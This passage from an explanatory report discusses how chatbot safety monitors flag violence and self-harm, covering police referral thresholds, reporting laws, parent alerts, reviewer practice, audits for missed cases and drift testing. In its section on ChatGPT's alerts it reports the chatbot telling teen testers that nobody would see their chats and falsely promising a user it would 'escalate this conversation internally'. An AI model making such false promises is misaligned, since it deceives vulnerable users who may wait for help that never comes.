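The change finds three additional dangerous users and sends the police to 49 additional harmless ones. By the threshold formula, it is worthwhile if a correct referral does more than about 16 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. That ratio may be harder to reach than it seems for a mass shooting, because a referral prevents an attack only if the police have grounds to act and act in time. The average benefit is therefore much smaller than the lives at stake. Evidence on police visits and forced hospital stays also suggests that mistaken visits can do serious harm.

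One missed case can't show which threshold is right. We now read the June 2025 decision knowing what happened in February, which the reviewers did not know. To judge their threshold, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying and how many of those users went on to attack someone, and OpenAI has published neither number. If there were 500 such accounts and one led to an attack, a rule that caught it would also have reported 499 people who attacked nobody. If there were only five, the case for a lower threshold would be very strong.

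O'Leary writes in the letter that OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of that work probably came before the shooting. When a company loosens its criteria, it should reread the closed cases that narrowly failed the old ones. O'Leary mentions no such review. It would have been a small job compared with reading new alerts, and it might have led a reviewer to look at the banned account again.

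### Writing criteria that a second reader can check

A company can keep some flexibility while still relying on checkable facts. For threats against other people, the hypothetical service could ask its reviewers to look for these facts and quote the words that support each one.

| Fact | What counts | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | The user writes that they will hurt somebody | Anger, or questions about past attacks |
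| Target | A person, a place or a group that somebody could warn | "People" or "everyone" |
| Time | A date, an event or "tonight" | "One day" |
| Access to means | The user says they have what they need | A general question about weapons |
| Preparation | The user reports a step already taken | A step taken by a character in a story |
| Persistence | The same threat on separate days | A joke repeated in one conversation |

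The rule might be to refer a user who states an intention and meets at least two of the other criteria, unless the surrounding messages show that the threat is a joke, a quotation or fiction. The threshold of two is a guess, and the company would have to test it on past cases before relying on it.

The exception for context is essential. Without it, the Tennessee 13-year-old's joke might have met the rule because it named a target and a day. A reviewer who saw only the flagged line could not have applied the exception.

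The Tumbler Ridge account would probably not have met this rule, since the public descriptions mention violent scenarios but no stated intention. The service therefore needs a way to handle cases that worry reviewers but don't meet the rule. It could have two reviewers and a clinician read each such case separately, and refer the user only if all three think violence may happen soon and can quote the passages that persuaded them. The company would record these referrals as based on judgement and count them separately from referrals based on listed facts.

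Counting referrals based on listed facts separately from those based on judgement would show whether the flexibility leads to more needless referrals. If the police later found a real danger in half of the referrals based on listed facts but in only one in fifty of those based on judgement, the company could tighten its criteria for judgement referrals and leave the others unchanged. The police would need to tell the company what they found. OpenAI promised Canada a direct point of contact so that referrals arrive quickly, and the police could send their findings back through the same channel.

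A company can also act without making a referral. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Ending the chat may stop the chatbot from feeding an obsession, but the user might have calmed down or said something that settled the doubt if the chat had continued. The service should probably try to de-escalate first.

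### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year and said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI also did not say how many conversations its reviewers had considered.

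Outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is good from the number of referrals alone. That number would rise if reviewers became better at finding danger, or if they became more nervous after Tumbler Ridge. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know at least how many cases were reviewed and what the police found.

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian authorities accuse the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

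The referral may well have protected a child. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty, so it can't yet count as a plot that OpenAI disrupted. Counting back 54 days from his release also puts the arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began.

The lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the user typed and not ChatGPT's replies. A violent sentence can mean something different if the chatbot had just proposed a crime story or asked the user to imagine the worst. Some monitors, including the one in Ash, read only the user's messages. That may be enough to fire a trigger, but a person deciding whether to call the police should see both sides of the conversation, and so should the police if the company shares any of it.

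OpenAI publishes more precise figures for its reports of suspected child exploitation. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports to the US clearing house for this material in the first half of 2026, though the total doesn't show how many were correct. OpenAI has promised a community safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to publishing any particular measure. The most useful additions would be the number of accounts reviewed, the share referred, and the outcome of each referral where the police disclose it.

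### Whether the law should require a report

OpenAI broke no law by staying silent about the Tumbler Ridge account. According to Van Dort, as of March 2026, Canadian and US law allowed but did not require companies to disclose a user's data in an emergency. The US Stored Communications Act allows disclosure when the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". That wording limits how flexible a company's criteria can become, because a reviewer who thinks a user might do something violent next year would struggle to call it an emergency.

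Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It doesn't cover suicide, which isn't a crime in the EU, and it is unsettled whether a private chat with a chatbot counts as hosting.

Van Dort proposes a US duty to report threats, modelled on the law about child exploitation material. Under that law, a provider that learns of such material must report it to a national tipline, which passes the report to the police. Fines for failing to report run up to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones. For threats, a panel of experts attached to the tipline would decide which reports the police should see. This would take the hardest decisions away from companies, which have their own interests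 to protect and whose staff may know little about violence. It would also apply the same threshold to every company's users.

Threats are harder to detect automatically than child exploitation material, because software can match many of those files against a catalogue and no such catalogue exists for sincere threats. Van Dort suggests that companies might have to report whatever their algorithms flag as a serious threat. At the error rates worked out earlier, a threat trigger with 99.9% specificity would send the tipline about 52,000 false alerts a year from the invented service alone. The duty to report would therefore have to begin after human review, which would leave the company with much of the decision that Van Dort wants to take away from it.

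Fines would also affect reviewers' choices. If the law punishes missed reports but not mistaken ones, a careful company will report every doubtful case. Tennessee's law on school threats had a similar effect. Because the child-protection law doesn't require a provider to search for anything, a company could reduce its duties by looking less. A detection duty such as Connecticut's, which covers clear expressions of imminent violence, would partly prevent this for companion chatbots.

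Van Dort acknowledges that a reporting law might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the danger was unclear. Such a law would help most with explicit threats, which companies have the least reason to hide.

### Telling parents

Notifying a parent is a milder step than calling the police, but it can still do harm if the danger is at home. Constantin (2026), in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*, describes a feature that Meta launched in July 2026 for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. An AI system looks for chats with Meta's assistant in which the teenager clearly refers to self-harm, and a person reviews every flagged chat before Meta notifies the parent. The notice includes expert advice on how to raise the subject but leaves out the teenager's exact words.

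Meta notifies the parent even when the teenager's intent is unclear. A message such as "I'll kill myself if there's another test" clearly refers to suicide but leaves the intent open, so the rule will produce many notices about exaggeration. Notifying may be the right choice for a teenager with kind parents, but it is the wrong default for one whose parents would punish them or throw them out, and the reviewer can't reliably tell which kind of parents a teenager has. Leaving the message out of the notice protects some privacy, but it also stops the parent from seeing that it was probably a joke.

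OpenAI may notify a parent with a linked account when its system and its reviewers detect "possible signs of acute distress". This wording is closer to describing an internal state, while Meta's is closer to describing what the user expressed, although both companies' reviewers may look at much the same messages. Meta is also building a way to alert emergency services when a chat suggests that someone, adult or teenager, is at imminent risk. OpenAI's published rule for calling the police covers only harm to others.

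#### The test of ChatGPT's alerts

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections, in August 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). In October, Common Sense Media, a US children's media charity, called it an unacceptable risk. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the charity's testers sent 450 prompts, many about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and only two notices reached a parent. This part of the test drew the most attention. In a separate set of tests, more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts.

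Only two of the 450 prompts led to an alert, or 0.4%, but the alerts may have caught a larger share of the cases that warranted one. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, so the other 199 shouldn't count as missed alerts. Some of the 251 may not have justified notifying a parent either, since that is a much stronger response than offering a crisis resource. A parent also needs only one notice per conversation, not one per message. If the 251 prompts came from 25 conversations that all warranted a notice, two alerts would mean a sensitivity of 8%.

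Even 8% would be very poor, and the separate tests look worse. If the system sent an alert for a quarter of such conversations and the accounts were independent, the chance of no alerts on twelve accounts would be about 3%.

They had something in common, so they may not have been independent. OpenAI replied that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours while it confirms who the parent is, and that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. An account without an active link can't produce a notice, however good the classifier is. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. This weakens OpenAI's explanation but doesn't refute it, since "several hours" could be longer than three.

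The charity also suspects that the alerts depend partly on an account's history, which a new test account lacks. The results are good evidence that a parent can't rely on the alerts soon after linking an account, but weaker evidence about accounts linked for months. Some parents will link an account the evening they become worried, so the early failure is serious in itself. OpenAI should tell parents plainly when the link becomes active. The test didn't measure false alarms, so it can't show whether OpenAI's threshold is too strict or whether something in the system was broken.

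Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, said that ChatGPT also told testers posing as teenagers that it would not tell anybody about their conversations. If the alerts work as OpenAI describes, that statement is false. A chatbot can also promise a review that will not happen. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, a user whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the problem, it said it would "escalate this conversation internally", which Adler describes as a false promise. A user who believes that a person is about to read her messages might wait for help that isn't coming. The chatbot needs accurate, fixed wording about who may read a conversation, and it should never announce a review unless the monitor has started one.

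### What reviewers need

The Pulitzer Center investigation describes overstretched reviewers at OpenAI, including Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. About a dozen employees still spent time on the Tumbler Ridge account. A company can be short of reviewers overall and still give a frightening case plenty of attention, so staffing figures alone don't show how well it makes decisions.

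Reviewers also see only what the company has chosen to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators spent early 2025 looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not see how many users were having disturbing conversations. More reviewers wouldn't have helped, because no trigger flagged those conversations for review.

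Reviewing alerts by a deadline requires more staff than the weekly workload suggests. OpenAI says it has committed to notifying parents in under an hour once accounts are linked, and it has a similar target for Trusted Contact. Suppose the invented service's second check leaves about 2,280 alerts a week, or 14 an hour on average. If the rate doubles late at night and each conversation takes 15 minutes to read, the service needs about seven reviewers on duty then to keep pace. It should order alerts by urgency, so that reviewers read a conversation in which a user writes "tonight" before one containing an essay on Juliet.

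The company also has to decide what happens if no reviewer has acted by the deadline. The system can show a helpline card or ask the user a question without a reviewer, but it should not notify the police without one. When a threat has no date, taking an extra day to consult someone may be more useful than deciding quickly. Tumbler Ridge was such a case, with eight months between the ban and the attack.

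Reviewers need enough of the conversation to apply the written criteria. OpenAI gives its reviewers limited access to the surrounding messages and relevant behaviour over time, and sends more serious cases for deeper investigation. A reasonable arrangement would show a reviewer the flagged message and the rest of that conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and require a written reason before opening older conversations. The reviewer should read the messages before seeing the software's label, because someone who has already seen the label "threat" is less likely to notice that a message is a joke.

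A clinician can help with cases the criteria don't settle, but can learn only so much from a transcript. In the VERA-MH study, even experienced clinicians with full transcripts often misjudged the simulated user's risk. The service should therefore ask the clinician which reading of the user's words is plausible, what the chatbot could ask next, and which response would do the least harm if that reading is wrong. Asking the clinician to diagnose the user would reintroduce the inference the designer set out to avoid.

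The reviewer should then record the quoted words, the criteria they met, the decision and any disagreement. In June 2025, some OpenAI employees reportedly raised alarms about the account. If they and their colleagues wrote down their reasons, the company can tell whether the criteria excluded a case that worried everyone or whether a majority misread it. Looser criteria would fix only the first problem. These records are extremely sensitive, so the company should keep them apart from users' accounts and delete them on a fixed schedule.

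OpenAI lets users appeal bans and other enforcement decisions. An appeal works well for a ban, because the company can restore the account, but poorly for a referral to the police, which the user may learn about only when they arrive. Warning the user first, as Trusted Contact does, is reasonable when she is the one in danger, but it could put a victim at risk when she has threatened someone else. In that case, the company can tell her after the referral, once the police agree it is safe.

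Someone also has to answer the appeal. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, says the campaign group reported harmful ChatGPT output through OpenAI's own channel and got one reply. Those reports were complaints about the chatbot's answers, not appeals, so they don't show how OpenAI treats banned users. If a referral was mistaken, the company should reply to the user, send a correction to everyone it told, and give her a copy she can show to a school, an employer or a court.

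## Checking the monitor once it is running

Reviewers and appeals can show a company which of its alerts were wrong, but not which cases the monitor missed, because conversations that produce no alert never reach a reviewer. Suppose the invented service's reviewers confirm 1,000 of last month's 2,000 alerts, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 50%. The company can't tell from these alerts whether there were 1,100 true cases that month, in which case the monitor caught 91% of them, or 5,000, in which case it caught 20%.

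To measure how many cases the monitor misses, someone has to read conversations it did not flag. The audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash is the best published example.

### The audit of Ash

Both Ash's conversational model and its separate classifier can offer a user crisis resources. For the audit, Stamatis and colleagues added a judge, a language model with long written instructions. It read each of 20,000 randomly chosen conversations four times. When the judge flagged suicidal or self-harm content that the classifier had not detected, two psychologists read the conversation. They agreed 97% of the time, and a third psychologist decided the remaining cases.

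| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | n/a |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also detected | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed as missed by the classifier | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Conversational model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

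The company raised the threshold in December because reviewing the September flags had taken more clinician time than it could sustain. Nobody read the conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice that month, so the classifier may have missed more than 80.

The three conversations in which neither layer provided resources all concerned self-harm. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact a person but gave no helpline. In the third, the chatbot talked the user through an urge to self-harm, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. The third conversation belongs among the audit's failures to show resources, but the user seems to have been helped.

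Another user had described a private code to Ash in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm, suicidal thoughts and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages because none explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm. The conversational model decoded them and gave crisis resources.

Stamatis and colleagues report an overall failure rate of 0.38% (three of the 800 conversations the judge flagged). This rate makes the system look better than it should, because at least 264 of the 800 conversations contained no talk of suicide or self-harm. Of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the chatbot also failed in three (3.75%).

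The paper doesn't report the classifier's sensitivity, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Clinicians found true cases in 1% of a random sample, which implies about 200 in the 20,000 conversations. If the classifier missed 80 of those, it caught about 60%. The random sample was small, so the real total could be from about 75 to 430. Even if it were 430, the classifier would have missed nearly one in five.

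Ash's maker employs most of the paper's authors and helped fund another author's research. An outside team should therefore repeat the audit, though the paper reports enough counts for readers to check its conclusions.

### What a clean sample can prove

The judge could also have missed cases, though it had flagged all six true cases that clinicians found in their blind review of 600 of these conversations. It had also flagged five that were not true cases, giving a positive predictive value of 54.5%. The chatbot had given crisis resources in all six true cases.

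The clinicians found no failures in 600 conversations, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate when no failures are seen. *Missing data as data* credits this result, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 600 conversations, the limit is 0.5%.

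A limit of 0.5% is high when only 1% of the conversations contained a true case. The sample can't rule out a failure rate of 0.5%, which would mean that half the people who wrote about suicide or self-harm got no resources.

The interval for the judge's sensitivity is wide for the same reason. If its true sensitivity were only 54%, the judge would still catch all six cases about 2.5% of the time (0.54^6), the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% interval. The 95% interval therefore runs from 54% to 100%. If the judge had caught 90 of 100 true cases, the interval would run from 82% to 95%. The 594 harmless conversations help estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but they can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses true cases.

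The rule of three also assumes that the readers would have noticed a failure, but two clinicians may both miss a veiled remark. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the search was before treating a count of zero as reassuring.

### Finding missed cases with less reading

At Ash's base rate of 1%, a company would have to read about 10,000 random conversations to find 100 true cases. At five minutes each, that takes 833 hours. At 0.15%, it would have to read about 66,700, which takes over 5,500 hours. (OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, so a "conversation" here means everything one user writes in a week.)

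Many triggers compute a score and fire when it reaches a threshold. The cases they miss tend to cluster just below that threshold, so sampling near it greatly reduces the work of finding them. Suppose the invented service's million users fall into these groups in one week.

| Score | Users | True cases | Users per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 11,335 | 1,350 | 8 |
| Just below it | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
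| Far below it | 978,665 | 50 | 19,573 |

Staff would have to review about 132,000 unflagged users at random to find 20 missed cases, but only about 2,000 in the group just below the threshold. Those 2,000 are a fifth of that group, so each case found represents five in the whole group, and staff would correctly estimate 100 misses there.

Missed cases are still hard to count among users far below the threshold. If staff review 3,000 of those users and find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1%, or 979 missed cases. The monitor's sensitivity could then be anywhere from 56% to 93%, even before allowing for error in the other estimates. A second detector that works differently can search that group for likely misses, as Ash's judge did. The user with the private code might have scored very low on the classifier.

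Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, estimated how many toxic comments a keyword filter had missed. They sorted the comments by a classifier's score and sampled more heavily where the answer was least certain, which reduced the labelling needed by up to half. A poor classifier reduces it less but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still label each sampled comment and the calculation accounts for how the sample was chosen.

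Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, grouped items and gave those that a model was likely to get wrong a higher chance of being selected for labelling. On one image collection with a 1% error rate, labelling 100 items chosen this way gave about the same precision as labelling 900 chosen at random. The gain was much smaller on other data, and a simpler method sometimes did better. None of these tests used messages about suicide, so a company should try the method on its own labelled set first.

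### Errors by language, dialect and age

A monitor can perform well on average but work poorly for some groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems on hate speech in 11 languages. One system, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, missed 9% of implicit hate in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. It wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless Hindi cases and 26% of the English ones, so a report that gave only false alarms would have made the system appear to work better in Hindi than in English.

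False alarm rates can differ between dialects of the same language. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) had people label the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, all the labellers were African American speakers of the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, detected anger in 60% of the tweets in this group that were labelled as not angry, compared with 25% for general American English. A violence monitor that used such a model would send reviewers many more false alarms about Black users.

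*YouthSafe* (2025) compared Aegis, a general filter, with one trained on young people's conversations. In a category covering self-harm, grooming and mental health, the youth filter scored 0.66 and Aegis 0.18 on a measure that combines PPV and sensitivity. The youth filter caught only 59% of cases and missed some early or subtle disclosures.

These checks need more true cases than most companies have. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a monitor normally misses 10% of cases, a company needs about 200 true cases in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language in which the monitor misses 20%. To detect a miss rate of 15%, it needs about 800. A language spoken by 2% of the invented service's users would produce about 30 true cases a week, so collecting 200 would take nearly seven weeks even if staff could find every one. It is more practical to start with test messages written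 by native speakers.

When there are few cases per group, chance alone produces large gaps between groups. If a monitor's true miss rate were 10% in each of ten languages, and the company tested 100 cases per language, the highest and lowest measured miss rates would differ by about nine percentage points on average. One test set in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* contained only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, so the measured sensitivity for Black patients could only be 0% or 100%.

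### Changes after an update

A monitor that passed its tests may behave differently months later. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes measuring drift as the share of a fixed set of test cases whose outcomes differ between two versions. If an update changes the outcome for 60 of 2,000 test conversations, the drift is 3%.

Some of that may be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when researchers asked again. The company should therefore run the old version twice before comparing it with the new one. It should also read the changed cases, because 60 genuine statements that no longer bring up a helpline card matter more than 60 changes split between both directions.

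The drift measure doesn't detect a worse answer of the same type, such as a referral to a helpline that has closed, so the content needs its own score. An update can also improve one kind of safety and worsen another. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, replayed 14 scripted conversations with three OpenAI models. The average score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.4 out of 10 with GPT-4o to 9.2 with the newer GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3. In a script about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 on detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman sell the scoring tool, so others should check the result.

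A company that buys its model from another provider may not know when the model is updated. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the one it had evaluated, and only five documented a way to request a fixed version. A provider can also change a safety classifier or a hidden instruction without changing the model's name. The invented service should therefore run its standard test messages every week, as well as before its own changes.

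Behaviour can also shift without an announced change. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) followed a companion chatbot for four weeks and found that the share of its replies that probed what a user meant fell by about six percentage points. The kinds of distress users brought to it had not changed enough to explain the drop. Tests that last only one conversation would not detect this drop.

### Scripted test users

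Public tests contain very few crises. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six health benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. Only 73 mentioned suicidal thoughts and 36 self-harm, and most of those came from posts on a medical forum. The newer benchmarks, which include the simulated dialogues, had nine questions mentioning suicidal thoughts and five mentioning self-harm. Children accounted for 6.4% of all questions and people over 65 for 4.6%. Even a perfect result on nine cases would be compatible with a true success rate of 66%, so a high benchmark score is almost no evidence of good performance in crises.

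A company can fill the gap with scripted users, whose situation it knows because it wrote the script. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote the opening scenarios and a language model played the teenager. When the chatbot suggested outside help or asked about something the teenager hadn't shared, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different answer. The teenager might accept help in one copy and decline it in another. Because the copies were identical up to that answer, any later difference in the chatbot's behaviour must come from the answer or from chance.

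Scripted users can also test the steps that classifier tests don't cover. The invented service could run 20 such accounts every day and check that the card appeared, a reviewer opened the case in time, and the notice reached a trusted contact's inbox. The contacts should be staff, and the system must block any message to the police. With a daily test like this on newly linked accounts, OpenAI would have known whether its alerts to parents were arriving.

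Simulated users are a poor guide to how often the monitor fails with real people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that they are easier for chatbots to deal with, are more easily satisfied and give far more positive feedback. *VERA-MH* (2026) says that nobody has settled what a realistic conversation should look like, since clinicians mostly know talk therapy and people write to chatbots more directly. Test scripts are also unlikely to include a private code of shapes and colours.

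### What happened to people after an alert

The Ash audit measured whether users saw crisis resources, but not whether the resources helped. The invented service could ask users, a day after they see a card, whether it was useful, and let them skip the question. If 5% of the 11,335 users who get a card each week replied, the service would have about 567 answers a week. People who left the service angry wouldn't reply, so it should also count how many users stop writing after seeing a card.

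A fall in use doesn't by itself show harm, because someone may have stopped writing in order to call a friend. The fairest test is to show each user one of two versions of the card at random and compare what happens next. Nobody is denied help this way, though the test can't show whether either version is better than no card. For stronger responses, the company can ask trusted contacts and the police what they found.

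Suicides are too rare to show whether the monitor works. With about three a week among a million users, even a useful monitor's effect on the total would not be detectable for years. The company would also seldom learn of a death.

### What to publish

Several US states require a count of referrals, but that count can't show whether a monitor works. Suppose two services each report 1,000 referrals. The first correctly referred 900 of its 1,000 true cases (90%), and the second 200 of its 2,000 (10%). OpenAI's total of more than 200 police referrals has the same weakness. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where a rise in removed posts may mean more hate speech, stricter moderation or a new policy.

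An accuracy figure can be just as uninformative. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the companies it covers to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, but doesn't specify which indicators. The keyword filter that Wei and colleagues studied was nearly 95% accurate, yet it found only a third of the toxic comments. They argue that companies should report PPV and sensitivity instead. A useful report on a safety monitor would include at least these figures.

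| Figure | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Number of users, and the estimated base rate | Whether more alerts mean more users or more distress |
| Sensitivity, its interval and the number of true cases behind it | How many people the monitor misses, and how sure the company is |
| PPV for each response | How many cards, notices and police visits were unneeded |
| Misses and false alarms by language and age | Which users get the worst service |
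| Typical and longest response times | Whether help comes in time at busy hours |
| Dates of changes to models, triggers and thresholds | Whether two periods are comparable |
| Known outcomes, appeals and corrections | Whether the responses helped or harmed people |

The report should also say who labelled the cases and who paid them. Companies should combine very small counts across larger areas. If a company reports one police referral in a small town, neighbours may work out whom it concerned.

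### Auditing without building profiles

Auditing for missed cases requires reading conversations that gave no cause for concern, which is itself an intrusion. The Ash audit used only conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research, with identifying details removed. Users who agree may differ from those who don't. The invented service could check this without reading any more conversations by comparing how often its trigger fires in each group.

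Ash's judge also received summaries of each user's earlier sessions, although its instructions told it to base its decision on the current one. A company that isn't allowed to keep a mental-health history shouldn't create one for an audit. It can give the judge only the sampled conversation and ask it what the user wrote, not whether she is suicidal. The judge might then miss coded language that the user had explained a month before.

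For a weekly audit, the company could sample 5,000 consenting users, weighted towards scores near the threshold, and copy their conversations into a separate store without names or account numbers. It would give the people who label the copies no access to accounts, and keep the labels from the people who manage accounts. After 30 days it would delete the text and keep only the counts. The company would read half a percent of its users' conversations each week. The separation and deletion are needed because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses, so a conversation isn't anonymous just because the names have been removed.

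Someone auditing a sample of conversations may find a person who seems to be in danger now. Nobody can offer that person help if the company has destroyed every link to the account, but keeping the link makes the audit another way of monitoring individuals. One compromise is to read the sample within two days and have a small, separate team hold the key linking conversations to accounts during that time. The team would identify an account only when the conversation met the same written criteria as an ordinary alert, and the consent form would have to tell users this.
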